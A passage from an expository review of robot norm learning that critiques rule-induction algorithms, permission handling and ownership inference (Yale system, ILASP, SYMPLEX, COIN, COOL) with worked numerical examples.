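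Giving the robot more predicates makes the right rule more likely to be available, but it also creates more accidental matches. If half of all objects have a property that is unrelated to the norm, the chance that it is true of three forbidden objects and false of one allowed object is 1 in 16. If the robot has 20 such properties, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one fits all four examples is about 72%. Tan and colleagues propose extending the vocabulary in future versions, partly by having the robot learn new objects and actions from single lessons. They also suggest selecting the relevant features automatically, which would help limit accidental matches.

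### Rules for a surgical training exercise

Rule induction from a few cases also works outside ownership. In *Inductive Learning of Robot Task Knowledge from Raw Data*, Meli and Fiorini (2025) applied it to peg transfer, an exercise that trainee surgeons use to practise keyhole surgery. A two-armed surgical robot has to put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour. If one arm can reach a ring but not the matching peg, it passes the ring to the other arm. The rules describe when an action is possible or sensible and what effect it has. Learning them is similar to learning social norms, and Meli and Fiorini could compare the results with a hand-written set of correct rules.

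Their data were video and movement recordings of just three runs, in which a person controlled the robot remotely. The runs differed by design, and in one of them rings sat on pegs of the wrong colour, so the operator had to clear a peg first. A program divided the recordings into separate actions without human labels and gave each action a confidence estimate. Simple predicates described the scene at each point, such as whether a gripper was closed or which ring an arm was at.

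A rule-induction program called ILASP then searched about 10,200 possible rules for each type of action. It minimised the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they failed to explain, with smaller penalties for doubtful examples. ILASP therefore chooses the shorter of two rules that fit equally well, whereas the published Algorithm 1 does not specify which to choose. In the household example, ILASP would choose "Casey's things" over "Casey's red things". However, this preference would not prevent a total ban after the first prohibition, because the empty rule, which would forbid everything, is the shortest.

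Meli and Fiorini tested the learned rules on 1,000 random scenes. The rules' average F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of correct answers that the rules find), was 0.88 out of 1. A version that learned only from the actions that occurred, ignoring the alternatives that did not, averaged about 0.7. For example, it learned that an arm may pull a ring off a peg whenever the arm is at the ring, but not that the gripper must be closed. Like the Yale robot before it is told about the sponge, this version had too little evidence of when a rule does not apply.

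Even the better version learned the accidental condition that an arm may move to a ring only if it can also reach the peg of the same colour. This would prevent the arm from fetching rings that it needs to pass across, and the rule covered only half of the permitted moves in the typical scene.

The robot then practised in three simulated scenes, where a user approved or rejected each action before it took place. ILASP stored approved actions as positive examples and rejected ones as negative examples. These labels are the reverse of the Yale system's because the rules describe what the robot may do. After a rejection, the user also named an acceptable action, and ILASP relearned the relevant rules. Relearning happened 13 times in 42 actions and typically took about three seconds.

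Meli and Fiorini report that this practice raised the average F1 score from 0.88 to 0.93, but the 11 scores in their tables, which cover all the rules, average only 0.87 after practice. The published figure may come from the six scores for when to take an action, which rose from an average of 0.85 to 0.93. The five scores for the effects of actions fell from an average of 0.92 to 0.80, mostly because the robot became much worse at predicting when an arm would be at a ring.

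The result is still encouraging, because the rules about when to act are more like norms. But most of that gain came from one rule, for moving to a peg. The rule about fetching rings, which had been too narrow, did not improve overall. After practice, it allowed every move it should have in the typical scene, but half of the moves it allowed were wrong.

Meli and Fiorini's robot never has to interpret silence, because the user judges every action. This makes sense in surgery, but approving each plate that a household robot picks up would be tedious. A household robot could more easily adopt their robot's practice of asking for an alternative after a rejection. If it responded to "Don't, that's Casey's!" by asking what it could pick up instead, the answer might give it the allowed object that Algorithm 1 needs.

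Like the Yale robot, the surgical robot depends on its vocabulary, since Meli and Fiorini assume that its designers know all the possible actions and relevant features in advance. That assumption is reasonable for rings and pegs, but in a home, people may object to things that the designers never thought to give the robot a predicate for.

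## Exceptions and rules stated outright

A robot that has learned not to pick up Casey's things will sooner or later be told to pick one up. Suppose it refuses to fetch Casey's umbrella from the hall, and someone says, "You may take that one." The permission contradicts the rule, and there are at least three possible explanations:

- The umbrella is an exception. Casey lends it to anybody but is strict about everything else.
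- The rule is too broad. The household shares whatever is in the hall, and the umbrella happened to come up first.
- The speaker has made a mistake, perhaps by confusing Casey's umbrella with the spare one.

The robot should behave differently in each case:

| Explanation | Casey's umbrella | Casey's other things in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| an exception | take it | leave them |
| a rule that is too broad | take it | take them |
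| a mistake | leave it | leave them |

But the robot hears the same words each time and stores the same record, `allow(pickUp, umbrella)`, so it cannot determine from one remark which explanation is right.

Further remarks can help a robot tell whether its rule is too broad or just has separate exceptions. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, argue that a learner should distinguish exceptions from errors in its data, and they do this by looking for patterns among the exceptions. If people then allow Casey's raincoat and Casey's torch, both from the hall, the rule is probably too broad. If they next allow a saucepan in the kitchen, separate exceptions are more likely. However, the robot has to do something about its rule before it hears any of these further remarks.

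### Subtracting from a rule

Tan and colleagues use a procedure called Algorithm 2 when someone allows an action that the rules forbid. It works roughly like this:

```
for each rule that covers the newly allowed object:
    among narrower versions that still cover it,
    find the one that covers forbidden objects least

    if its score is below the threshold:
        subtract that version from the rule
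```

The score is the total true positive value, which measures how much a version covers forbidden objects, summed over the stored examples that the original rule covers. Algorithm 1 searches for a ban that covers few allowed objects, while Algorithm 2 tries to remove part of a ban without allowing many forbidden objects.

To continue the example, suppose people have told the robot not to pick up Casey's red mug and blue bowl, both in the kitchen. The umbrella is black. Nobody has mentioned Casey's silver laptop, also in the hall, or Casey's black coat, in the bedroom.

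| Piece to subtract | Score | Laptop | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| all Casey's things | 2 | freed | freed |
| Casey's things in the hall | 0 | freed | still forbidden |
| Casey's black things | 0 | still forbidden | freed |
| Casey's black things in the hall | 0 | still forbidden | still forbidden |

Three pieces tie at 0. If the robot picks "Casey's things in the hall", the subtraction gives:

```
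old rule:   don't pick up Casey's things
subtract:   Casey's things in the hall
new rule:   don't pick up Casey's things
            that are not in the hall
```

The robot may now take the umbrella, but also the laptop, because it treats anything no rule forbids as allowed. The score doesn't prevent this because it counts only objects the robot has records about. If someone had already forbidden the laptop, "Casey's things in the hall" would have scored 1 and ranked below the two pieces that don't cover the laptop.

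As with Algorithm 1, the published pseudocode gives no way to break ties. A preference for shorter rules would have protected Casey's bowl when the robot was learning the ban, but it would be risky when the robot is removing part of a ban, because a piece with fewer conditions lifts the ban on more things. A cautious robot would instead favor more conditions and choose "Casey's black things in the hall".

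Subtracting that piece takes two rules, because an object falls outside it if it is somewhere else or another colour. One rule forbids Casey's things that are not in the hall, and the other forbids Casey's things that are not black. Tan and colleagues name the subtraction function without defining it, but it returns a list of rules, which fits this method. In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) describe the method explicitly for their own system, which writes one new rule for each condition in the exception.

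A single permission can also change several rules. If the umbrella is wet and the robot has a separate rule against picking up wet things, Algorithm 2 tries to narrow both rules, because either one alone would still forbid picking up the umbrella. But the same search could also allow the robot to pick up the muddy boots beside the umbrella.

### How much a permission frees

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in ordinary language. In *A Problem about Permission*, Lewis (1975) imagines a master who has ordered a slave to carry rocks every day and to stay away from the wine. On Thursday the master says that the slave need not work tomorrow. This permits the slave to rest on Friday, but presumably not to rest on Saturday or drink the wine. Lewis asks what principle the slave uses to infer these unstated limits.

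Commands are easier for a robot to interpret than permissions. A command rules out whatever would violate it and leaves everything else unchanged, while a permission allows some ways of doing the thing it mentions but doesn't specify which.

One answer Lewis considers is to keep a list of requirements and strike out any that conflict with the permission to take Friday off. If the list has a separate entry for each day, this removes only Friday's work. But the same duties could be listed as "carry rocks every morning" and "carry rocks every afternoon". Both entries conflict with a free Friday, and striking them out frees Saturday too. The result depends on how the list divides the duties, even though both lists require the same behaviour.

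Algorithm 2 is more precise because it can remove part of a rule, but its result still depends on wording, in this case the robot's predicates. A robot with a predicate for umbrellas could exempt only Casey's umbrellas, while one that can detect only rooms would have to exempt the whole hall.

In *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, Yablo (2011) replies to Lewis with a rule based on reasons. When a permission lifts a ban, an action stays forbidden if there was another reason against it that could have applied even if the slave had obeyed the ban. Skipping work on Saturday is an offence whether or not the slave works on Friday, so it stays forbidden after the slave is permitted to skip Friday. Likewise, taking Casey's laptop would be wrong whatever happened to the umbrella, so the laptop stays off limits.

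Yablo's proposal works if the speaker meant only the umbrella, but it would be too narrow if the speaker was using the umbrella as an example of things in the hall. The robot would also need to know why each action was forbidden, but the Yale records list only the action, the object and the verdict.

### When the exception stays in the database

Sometimes Algorithm 2 finds nothing it can safely subtract from a rule. Suppose Casey has two black umbrellas on the hall stand and lets the robot take one but forbids the other because it is an heirloom. If the robot's predicates cannot distinguish them, every piece that contains the allowed umbrella also contains the heirloom and scores at least 1. With a threshold of 1 or less, the rule doesn't change. The exception remains only in the permissions database, so the robot may take the allowed umbrella but must leave everything else of Casey's alone.

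This is the right outcome if the speaker meant a true exception, but the robot reached it because it lacked a predicate for wooden handles. With one, it might have lifted the rule for everything of Casey's that has a wooden handle. Whether the Yale system treats a permission as an exception or as evidence against the rule therefore depends partly on which predicates it has, regardless of what the speaker meant.

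Whether the robot revises the rule also depends on how many permissions people have given, because Tan and colleagues set a 10% limit on conflicts. If the remark about the umbrella is the only conflict, the robot revises the rule when the household has given just a few permissions. After 20 permissions, it keeps the rule and may take the remark as a sign that the umbrella isn't Casey's after all.

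A well-supported rule can reasonably survive one contrary remark, but the 10% limit applies to all the permissions together, not only to those relevant to that rule. Nineteen remarks about hot pans would therefore protect the rule about Casey's things as well as 19 remarks about Casey's things would.

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that deliberately keeps specific cases separate from general rules. In its example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and hears "Not there." The objection could be about the laptop or the edge. If the robot has already received feedback on the same action in a nearly identical situation, it follows that feedback. Otherwise, it combines predictions from memory, from a set of about 1,800 possible rules, and from a learner that can pick up patterns outside those rules. It gives more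 weight to the sources that have better predicted earlier feedback.

In simulations where the feedback was also simulated, this method did better than a memory of corrections alone, in both new and repeated situations. An exception stored this way need not damage the general rule. But scenes that look similar can require different actions, as with the two umbrellas. Zhang and colleagues also report that adapting reliably when requirements change is still an unsolved problem. The Yale database has a related weakness because its records have no time limits.

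### Rules that people state outright

People can avoid some of this guesswork by stating a rule. Tan and colleagues use the term dual-mode instruction for teaching by single examples and by rules stated outright, within one system. Algorithm 3 handles a stated prohibition in three steps:

1. If the existing rules already cover everything the stated rule would forbid, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, add conditions to the stated rule where this makes it cover allowed objects less.
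3. If the resulting score is below the threshold, merge the rule into the rule set.

Suppose the robot has already recorded that it may take Casey's umbrella from the hall, and Casey then says, "Don't touch my things!" This rule scores 1 because it covers the umbrella. The rule "Don't touch Casey's things unless they are in the hall" scores 0, so the robot could adopt it instead.

"Casey's red things" also scores 0. Algorithm 1's rule must cover the object somebody has just forbidden, but Algorithm 3's rule doesn't have to keep covering any particular object. The pseudocode would therefore let one old permission narrow a ban on all Casey's things to a ban on the red ones. The robot also counts silence as permission, so even a mistake that nobody saw could narrow a rule that Casey stated outright.

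If every version scores too high, the system discards the stated rule. The pseudocode has no step for telling the speaker, so Casey would reasonably assume that the robot had understood.

A stated rule is also easy to damage later. Stating it creates no records about particular objects, so there may be no forbidden examples to count against a subtraction. If Casey's ban came before the permission for the umbrella, every piece that Algorithm 2 could subtract would score 0, however large. Tan and colleagues do not specify whether the search can return the original rule without adding a condition. If it can, the permission could remove the whole ban.

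Algorithm 4 handles stated permissions, such as "You may pick up anything in the hall." It adds conditions until the permission covers as few forbidden objects as possible, then subtracts the narrowed permission from every rule. If someone has already forbidden the laptop in the hall, the robot can narrow the permission to exclude it.

The permission does not become a rule, because the system's rules can only forbid things. If no ban covers the hall when someone gives the permission, nothing changes, and a ban the robot learns later can still cover the hall.

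Tan and colleagues suggest that if the robot induces a wrong rule, a person can correct it by stating the right one. According to the pseudocode, this works when the induced rule is too narrow. If the robot has learned a rule for only Casey's red things and someone states the rule for all of Casey's things, merging removes the narrower rule.

Stating a prohibition does not correct an induced rule that is too broad. Suppose the robot has wrongly concluded that it must not pick up anyone's things, and someone tells it, "Don't pick up Casey's things." The existing rule already covers those, so Algorithm 3 stops at its first step and the robot still refuses to fetch Blake's slippers. The person would have to say that the robot may pick up Blake's things. To know that, they would need to find out what the robot had learned, which is possible because the rules are explicit and a person can read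 them. Tan and colleagues expect a mixture of examples and stated rules to improve performance, but their simulated tests did not measure this kind of repair.

### What speakers leave out

Algorithms 3 and 4 may narrow a stated rule but never widen it. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which listeners expect cooperative speakers to follow. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, and the maxim of relevance is to say only what matters.

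Tan and colleagues make two assumptions about how people state rules. The first is that people omit details that the context supplies, such as the unspoken "while I'm using it" in "Don't touch my stuff!" The second is that people don't state a specific rule when they mean a more general one. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" almost never means "Don't touch people's stuff!", even if the robot ought to learn the general rule too.

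People omit details when they state rules, and nobody could list every exception in advance. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who says, "Do not share my medical records." Karli may be happy for her mother to know about her prescriptions but has never said so. Olson and colleagues therefore treat the step from what people say to what they believe as an estimate.

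A robot can recognise that a rule is missing a detail and still be unable to add it. If Casey once let the robot move the laptop when nobody was using it, the robot has a reason to narrow "Don't touch my stuff!" But its rules cannot express "while I'm using it", so it has to distinguish the laptop from Casey's other things by some other property, such as being silver.

Sometimes a speaker means a rule exactly as stated. Casey may say "Don't touch any of my things, ever" to withdraw earlier permissions, but Algorithm 3 would still try to preserve them. Olson and colleagues instead let a later ban override earlier permissions. Their system records when each statement was made and works out what is permissible from all the statements together. A later permission can also create an exception to a broader ban, as when Karli allows the system to tell her husband about her prescriptions. But if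 she later forbids sharing her medical records in general, that ban overrides the narrower permission.

This allows for a change of mind, but it also cancels exceptions that the speaker forgot to repeat. With medical records it is probably the better guess, because the system cannot take back what it has disclosed. A wrong guess about an umbrella is easy to correct. Keeping the original statements has another advantage over the Yale method, because later reasoning can use the broad ban and its exception separately instead of only the edited rule.

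The assumption that people don't state a narrower rule than they mean is much less reliable. A person who says "Don't touch Casey's mug" may have mentioned the mug only because the robot was reaching for it, and may well want the robot to leave Casey's plate alone too. Grice's maxim of quantity could explain this remark just as easily, because naming the mug was enough to stop the robot.

The Yale system can handle this if it treats the remark as an object-specific permission, because Algorithm 1 is allowed to generalise from one object to others. But if the speaker says "Don't touch Casey's mugs" and the robot has a predicate for mugs, that is a stated rule, and Algorithm 3 will not extend it to Casey's plates. The robot could therefore look for a wider meaning after hearing "mug" but not after hearing "mugs", though it could still learn the wider rule later if someone forbade a plate.

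A narrow reading has advantages. In the Baxter demonstration, the robot had learned a rule about the first user's things only, so it could obey the second user, who had claimed the object. A rule protecting everybody's belongings would have made it refuse the apparent owner too. The narrow reading seems reasonable for phrases like "my stuff", because a speaker who meant everyone's stuff could have said so just as briefly. It seems less reasonable for a remark prompted by whatever the robot happens to be holding.

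### Revising rules against described cases

A designer can also test a set of norms on imagined situations before putting it into use. In the method of Corapi and colleagues, the designer describes a sequence of events and the correct verdicts. If the rules give different verdicts, a program proposes revisions. It can delete a rule, add one without conditions, or add or delete a condition in an existing rule. It looks for the revision that needs the fewest changes, and the designer chooses among the proposals.

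In one example, members of a file-sharing group who have downloaded one block of a file must share a block before downloading another, but VIPs are exempt. The original rules omitted the exemption, and one of them contained a typing error. The designer described six downloads, including two by a VIP called Charlie who shared nothing in between, and specified which should count as violations.

The program correctly added "unless the member is a VIP" to the rule that withdraws permission after a download. But it deleted the condition containing the typing error instead of correcting it. The rules then counted downloads that nobody had made, producing unwanted violations at every point in the sequence. The designer noticed these and added that no other violations should occur. In the next round, the program kept the VIP exemption and repaired the faulty condition.

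The first revision satisfied everything the designer had asked for with only two edits, but one of them was badly wrong. The same could happen with the umbrella. Adding "not in the hall" is a single edit that satisfies every verdict anyone has given, but it also exempts the laptop from the rule.

Corapi and colleagues' method can widen a rule by deleting a condition, which Algorithm 2 cannot do. A designer also inspects the consequences and describes more cases. They show that, given a complete set of cases, the method would reach the intended rules if its language can express them, but they acknowledge that this is an ideal. They developed the method for revising norms before a system goes into use. A household could do something similar by asking the robot what it would now do with the laptop before letting it act in the hall.

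### Leaving the rule in force

A robot may not need to rewrite the old rule. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a system, SYMPLEX, in which one part learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When its top-ranked action is one that human experts never took in their demonstrations, a rule-induction program searches for a general rule against such actions. Breaking the rule then reduces the agent's reward, and newer rules carry larger penalties.

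Deane and Ray tested the method in a traffic simulation, where it learned to stay on the road and to enter junctions only on a green light. They then gave it demonstrations from a larger map with a pothole in the road, and it learned not to drive into the pothole. If the rules about the road and the pothole had both been absolute, the car would have been stuck, unable to drive on or leave the road. Because breaking a rule carried a penalty instead, the car left the road, went round the pothole and returned.

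Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the destination scores 20 points, taking the detour loses 5 and hitting the pothole loses 10. The detour then scores highest, with 15 points, compared with 10 for driving through the pothole and 0 for stopping. "Stay on the road" remains in force everywhere, so the car gains nothing by leaving the road where there is no pothole. SYMPLEX doesn't need to calculate how much of the old rule to subtract.

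A person can also help the system find the exception sooner. When the system first proposes "stay on the road", the person can show it an informative example, or reject the rule and point it towards rules that mention potholes.

In the pothole example, the car left the road because a second prohibition outweighed the first. But "You may take that one" prohibits nothing, so it gives the robot no new penalty to outweigh the one for touching Casey's things. The robot might still fetch the umbrella if the errand were valuable enough, but the same calculation might lead it to take the laptop. Giving newer rules more weight is also a crude way to rank them, because a household may teach the robot about hot pans before coasters, even though hot pans matter more. *Symplex* is a three-page paper that demonstrates its method in one simulated setting, and it does not measure how often the method finds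 the right exception.

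## Ownership as a property the robot cannot see

A camera can show that a mug is red and standing on a desk, but not that it is Casey's. Many norms depend on facts like this, such as whether someone is saving the last slice of cake or has finished with the newspaper. A robot can learn the right rule and still break it if it gets one of these facts wrong.

The best visible clue to ownership is who has the object, but it often misleads. In *Possession is not always the law*, Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) told children stories in which one doll had a toy but a spoken statement said it belonged to another doll. By the age of four, children mostly believed the statement, while younger children gave mixed answers. A robot can also rely on what people say, but they will tell it who owns only a few of the objects in a home, so it has to guess about the rest.

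### A relation and a set of rules

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* describes the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's argument that ownership consists of many relations among people concerning a thing, not just a link between a person and the thing. Because the mug is Casey's, Casey is free to drink from it, other people have a duty to leave it alone, and Casey can release them from that duty by lending it. In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard parts of ownership, including the rights to use a thing, decide who else may use it, destroy it and pass it on.

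Different people can hold different rights over the same object. If Casey rents a furnished room, Casey may use the desk, but only the landlord may throw it away. Supporters of "bundle theory", who see property as only a collection of such rights, conclude that it is meaningless to ask who the real owner is. A robot could apply this view by working out whose permission each action needs. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that one person usually holds all the rights over movable things such as umbrellas and toothbrushes. A single "owned by" relation is therefore a reasonable simplification for most of what a household robot handles.

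The Yale system stores who owns what separately from the rules about ownership. Each object has a list of probabilities, one for each known person, and the rules specify which actions ownership forbids. If Casey gives the mug to Blake, the robot has to update the mug's probabilities but not the rules. An object's probabilities can add up to more than 1 because people can own things together. A teapot with 0.9 for Casey and 0.9 for Blake is probably shared.

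### Guessing from position, colour and handling

Tan and colleagues gave the robot two ways to estimate these probabilities. One is to compare an object with others whose owners it has been told about. For example, an object on Casey's desk, among Casey's things, is probably Casey's. The robot compares objects by their position, their colour and how recently each person handled them.

It does this with kernel logistic regression. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two objects are. To estimate whether a pen is Casey's, the system adds up evidence from the objects with known owners, giving more influence to those that resemble the pen. Casey's objects generally count in favour and other people's against. A logistic curve then turns the total, s, into a probability:

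P(Casey owns the pen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Casey's mug has a weight of +2 and Blake's notebook a weight of −2. The pen's similarity is 0.9 to the mug and 0.1 to the notebook. The total is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83 that Casey owns the pen. The system makes a separate estimate for each person, so a high probability for Casey does not lower Blake's.

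This method suits a robot that has heard only a few ownership claims, and it can also learn from uncertain ones. But it works only if the clues are good. In the simulated tests, each person's five blocks lay close together, and owners handled their blocks about 100 times as often as other people did. Colour was random, so the system had to learn to ignore it. Position and handling are less reliable clues in real homes, where a jacket over the back of Casey's chair may be a visitor's and Blake may use Casey's charger every day.

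### What a ban reveals about the owner

The robot's other source of evidence is what people forbid. Suppose its only rule is that it must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody, and someone stops it from throwing away a scarf. If the rule is right and complete, the scarf must belong to somebody.

The system uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence:

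P(Alexis owns it, given the ban) = P(ban, if Alexis owns it) × P(Alexis owns it) / P(ban)

Suppose the robot knows only Alexis and Blake. Before the ban, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to Alexis owning the scarf and 0.5 to Blake owning it, and it treats the two events as independent.

1. The chance that neither owns it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
2. The robot therefore expects a ban with probability 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.
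3. If Alexis owns the scarf, the rule certainly forbids throwing it away, so P(ban, if Alexis owns it) is 1. The same is true for Blake.
4. The new probabilities are 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46 for Alexis and 0.5 / 0.65 = 0.77 for Blake.

The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because Alexis and Blake may share the scarf. The ban raised both by the same factor, so it shows that somebody owns the scarf but doesn't help the robot choose between them. If Blake then claims the scarf, that fully explains the ban, and the probability that Alexis owns it drops back to 0.3.

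A ban is weaker evidence when the robot has another reason to expect it. Suppose a second rule forbids throwing away anything from the hall:

| Chance that the scarf is from the hall | Chance of a ban | Alexis, after the ban | Blake, after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the robot was certain that throwing the scarf away was forbidden, whoever owned it. The ban is therefore no evidence of who owns the scarf, and both probabilities stay the same.

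A ban is more informative when the robot's rule is about one person. If the robot's only rule protected Alexis's things, the ban would raise the probability that Alexis owns the object to 1 and leave Blake's at 0.5. If none of its rules mentioned ownership, a ban would not change its estimates.

### A new rule or an unknown owner

Bayes' rule gives sensible answers here only if the robot already knows the household's rules. But the robot learns those rules from bans too, and to learn a rule about ownership it has to know who owns the forbidden objects. An unexpected ban may mean that the robot is missing a rule or that it is wrong about the owner.

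A robot might give a thin glass vase that came with the flat a 1% chance of being Alexis's and a 2% chance of being Blake's, so it is about 97% sure that nobody owns it. Somebody says, "Don't throw that away," because the vase would shatter in the bin. The robot has no rule about fragile things, and its only rule, which is about ownership, gave the ban a probability of about 0.03. The robot divides each ownership probability by that small number, which raises Alexis's to 34% and Blake's to 67%. It is now certain that at least one of them owns the vase, although the speaker said nothing about ownership.

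The system guards against this mistake by looking for a new rule when more than 10% of the permissions conflict with its current rules. But that limit doesn't depend on anything about the vase. If the ban is the twentieth permission the robot has received, and the other 19 fit the rules, the robot keeps its rules and concludes that the vase has an owner.

More bans on fragile things would eventually push the conflicts over the 10% limit, which is some protection. But a robot with no predicate for "fragile" might then find no acceptable rule, and the conflicts would stay above the limit. If the system follows its published description literally, it would then stop using bans to infer owners, even for scarves.

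Tan and colleagues say that, ideally, the robot would infer the rules and the owners together. This requires a prior, which is how likely the robot thinks each possible rule is before it sees any examples, and they had no principled way to choose one. Suppose the robot in the vase example had given a 20% chance that the household protects fragile things, and could see that the vase was fragile. The probability it gave to a ban would then have been 1 − 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.224. After the ban, the chance of a rule about fragile things would be 89%, and the chance that the vase had an owner only 13%. The exact figures depend on the invented 20%, but the robot would no longer treat the ban as proof of ownership.

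*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models people as inferring norms and other people's desires together, since either can explain an action. Desires vary from person to person but norms are shared, so an observer can combine evidence about a norm from several people. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), Oldenburg and Tan gave simulated agents an explicit prior over possible norms, including a norm against taking apples from another agent's territory. However, coloured markings showed whose territory was whose and every agent could see everything, so the agents had to infer the rules but not who owned the apples.

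### Keeping guesses from confirming themselves

Combining the two sources of evidence creates another danger. Suppose the robot guesses from a lamp's position that the lamp is Blake's, and uses that guess to learn a rule about Blake's things. Someone forbids the robot to move the lamp, and the new rule makes this look like evidence that Blake owns it. If the robot then used that conclusion to train its predictor, it would count its original guess as fresh evidence.

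The Yale system avoids this by letting information flow in only one direction. It uses predictions from an object's position, colour and handling as the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule, unless a person has made an explicit claim, which takes precedence. It reports the results when someone asks who owns an object, but never uses them to train the predictor or learn rules.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the parts worked together by telling the system who owned half of the 20 blocks and what it was allowed to do with them. They then checked its beliefs about who owned the other half. The results are averages over 100 runs:

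| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| prediction only | 0.904 | 0.757 |
| prediction and Bayes' rule, with learned rules | 0.897 | 0.747 |
| prediction and Bayes' rule, with the correct rules supplied | 0.896 | 0.744 |

The F1 score is more useful than accuracy here. Each block had at most one owner among three people. If accuracy counts every pairing of a block and a person, a system that always answered "not the owner" would score 0.75 on accuracy but 0 on F1.

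Tan and colleagues conclude from the nearly equal rows that the parts do not interfere with each other. But the test could hardly have shown interference, because a ban changes the system's beliefs only about the object it concerns, and nobody had given any permissions for the blocks in the test. The small differences between the rows may be due to chance. Tan and colleagues also report that the system infers the right owners when it receives permissions without ownership claims. They give no figures because, they argue, this follows from a correct implementation of Bayes' rule, which is true when the rules are right and complete. A harder test would have included bans with reasons the robot had no rule for, like the ban on the vase.

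### Asking the household

More recent systems have better evidence of ownership. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes COIN, which uses a language model, GPT-4o, to score how likely each person is to own an object. COIN gives the model each person's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object and how, and information about nearby and similar-looking objects. The model can then infer that a laptop probably belongs to the father who works in an office, even if his son used it last.

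A language model's scores are not reliable probabilities, so COIN uses conformal prediction, which turns scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. COIN first scores objects whose owners it knows and finds a cut-off that a true owner reaches in at least 80% of cases. For a new object, everyone who reaches the cut-off counts as a plausible owner. If the cut-off is 0.6 and a cup scores 0.7 for Mary, 0.65 for Tom and 0.1 for Bob, the robot has reason to ask whether the cup is Mary's or Tom's.

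The guarantee is weaker than Hashimoto and colleagues state. They write that the set will contain all the true owners at least 80% of the time, but their formula uses only the highest score among the true owners. For a shared object, the set is therefore guaranteed only to include at least one of the owners at least 80% of the time.

COIN was tested in a simulated home with three family members, 34 objects and a week of recorded activity. Some objects had one user, others were sometimes borrowed, and others were shared. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right set of owners.

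| Method | All objects | One user | Borrowed | Shared | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | 98.8% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 28.4 |
| COIN without questions | 57.4% | – | – | – | 0 |
| whoever used it last | 58.8% | 100% | 60.0% | 11.1% | 0 |

The last row shows that recent handling is a poor clue to ownership once people borrow and share. Hashimoto and colleagues present this method as in the style of the Yale system, but it leaves out position, colour and everything people say about ownership, so 58.8% is not a score for the Yale system itself.

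COIN's 98.8% result is less impressive than it looks, because the system asked an average of 28.4 questions about 34 objects. Without questions, it did slightly worse than a method that names each object's last user as its owner. COIN was meant to ask only when several owners remained plausible, but it keeps asking until it is about as certain of every object's owner as it was in the surest 5% of the cases used to set the cut-off. It may therefore ask about an object with only one plausible owner if that person's score isn't high enough.

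The background information mainly reduced the number of questions COIN needed to ask. Without the family members' roles and occupations, COIN reached 98.5% with 33.3 questions. Without the usage history, it reached 98.8% with 32.5. A family might put up with 28 questions once, when the robot arrives, but objects change owners and new ones come into the house. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that COIN does not yet handle long-term changes of ownership. They also assume that the robot has accurate records of who used what.

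### Watching instead of asking

In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a robot collects such records itself. The system runs on a four-legged Spot robot, recognises people and objects it has seen before, and notes who did what with which object. It moves between rooms to look for new activity. When somebody says "Find my backpack", a language model reviews the records and decides whether the object belongs to a particular person, is shared, or has no known owner. It treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and repeated use as stronger evidence than a single use. The system works out the owner again for each request, so its answer can change as the evidence changes.

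Huber and colleagues report 100% accuracy on ownership in a simulated office log, but they tested only five questions. A version without the records of people using objects scored 33%. In a more demanding test on three hours of sitcom footage, in which characters change clothes and pass things around, COOL answered 84.3% of 30 ownership questions correctly. When the researchers simulated frequent confusion between people's identities, accuracy fell to 50%. A household robot that cannot reliably tell two sisters apart would make similar mistakes about who owns what.

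The researchers also tested the robot in a real office with ten people and 20 objects. Four of the five navigation tasks required it to know who owned something, such as which of two similar backpacks was Simba's. The robot succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on each task. However, the researchers loaded the necessary observations into its memory before each task, so the runs show that it can use such evidence, but not how long it would take to collect enough on its own.

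COOL asks no questions, but it has to keep a long-term record of what everyone does, which some households may dislike more than being questioned. Huber and colleagues recommend consent, restricted access and limits on how long the robot keeps the data. They concede that the ownership of borrowed or briefly handled objects remains uncertain, and suggest that the robot could ask about those.

COIN and COOL identify owners so that a robot can fetch the right cup or find the right backpack, but they don't learn what ownership forbids. A robot could use their estimates as starting probabilities in the Yale method. It would then have fewer surprising bans to explain, though it would still have to interpret the ban on the vase.

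### When people disagree about the owner

All these systems assume that ownership questions have a correct answer. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined cases where people dispute who owns something. They wrote 42 scenarios with competing claims and asked 108 people recruited in China to divide 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each. They gave the same task to 24 language model configurations, five times each. In one scenario, a person weaves a rabbit from somebody else's grass. In another, a couple separates after years of sharing a piano that one of them bought before they met.

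The researchers measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical allocations. Models were about as similar to people (0.698) as people were to each other (0.700), but much more similar to one another (0.829). Models settled on a shared judgment in 28 scenarios, and people did in 18. People formed distinct camps in 14 scenarios and models in 5.

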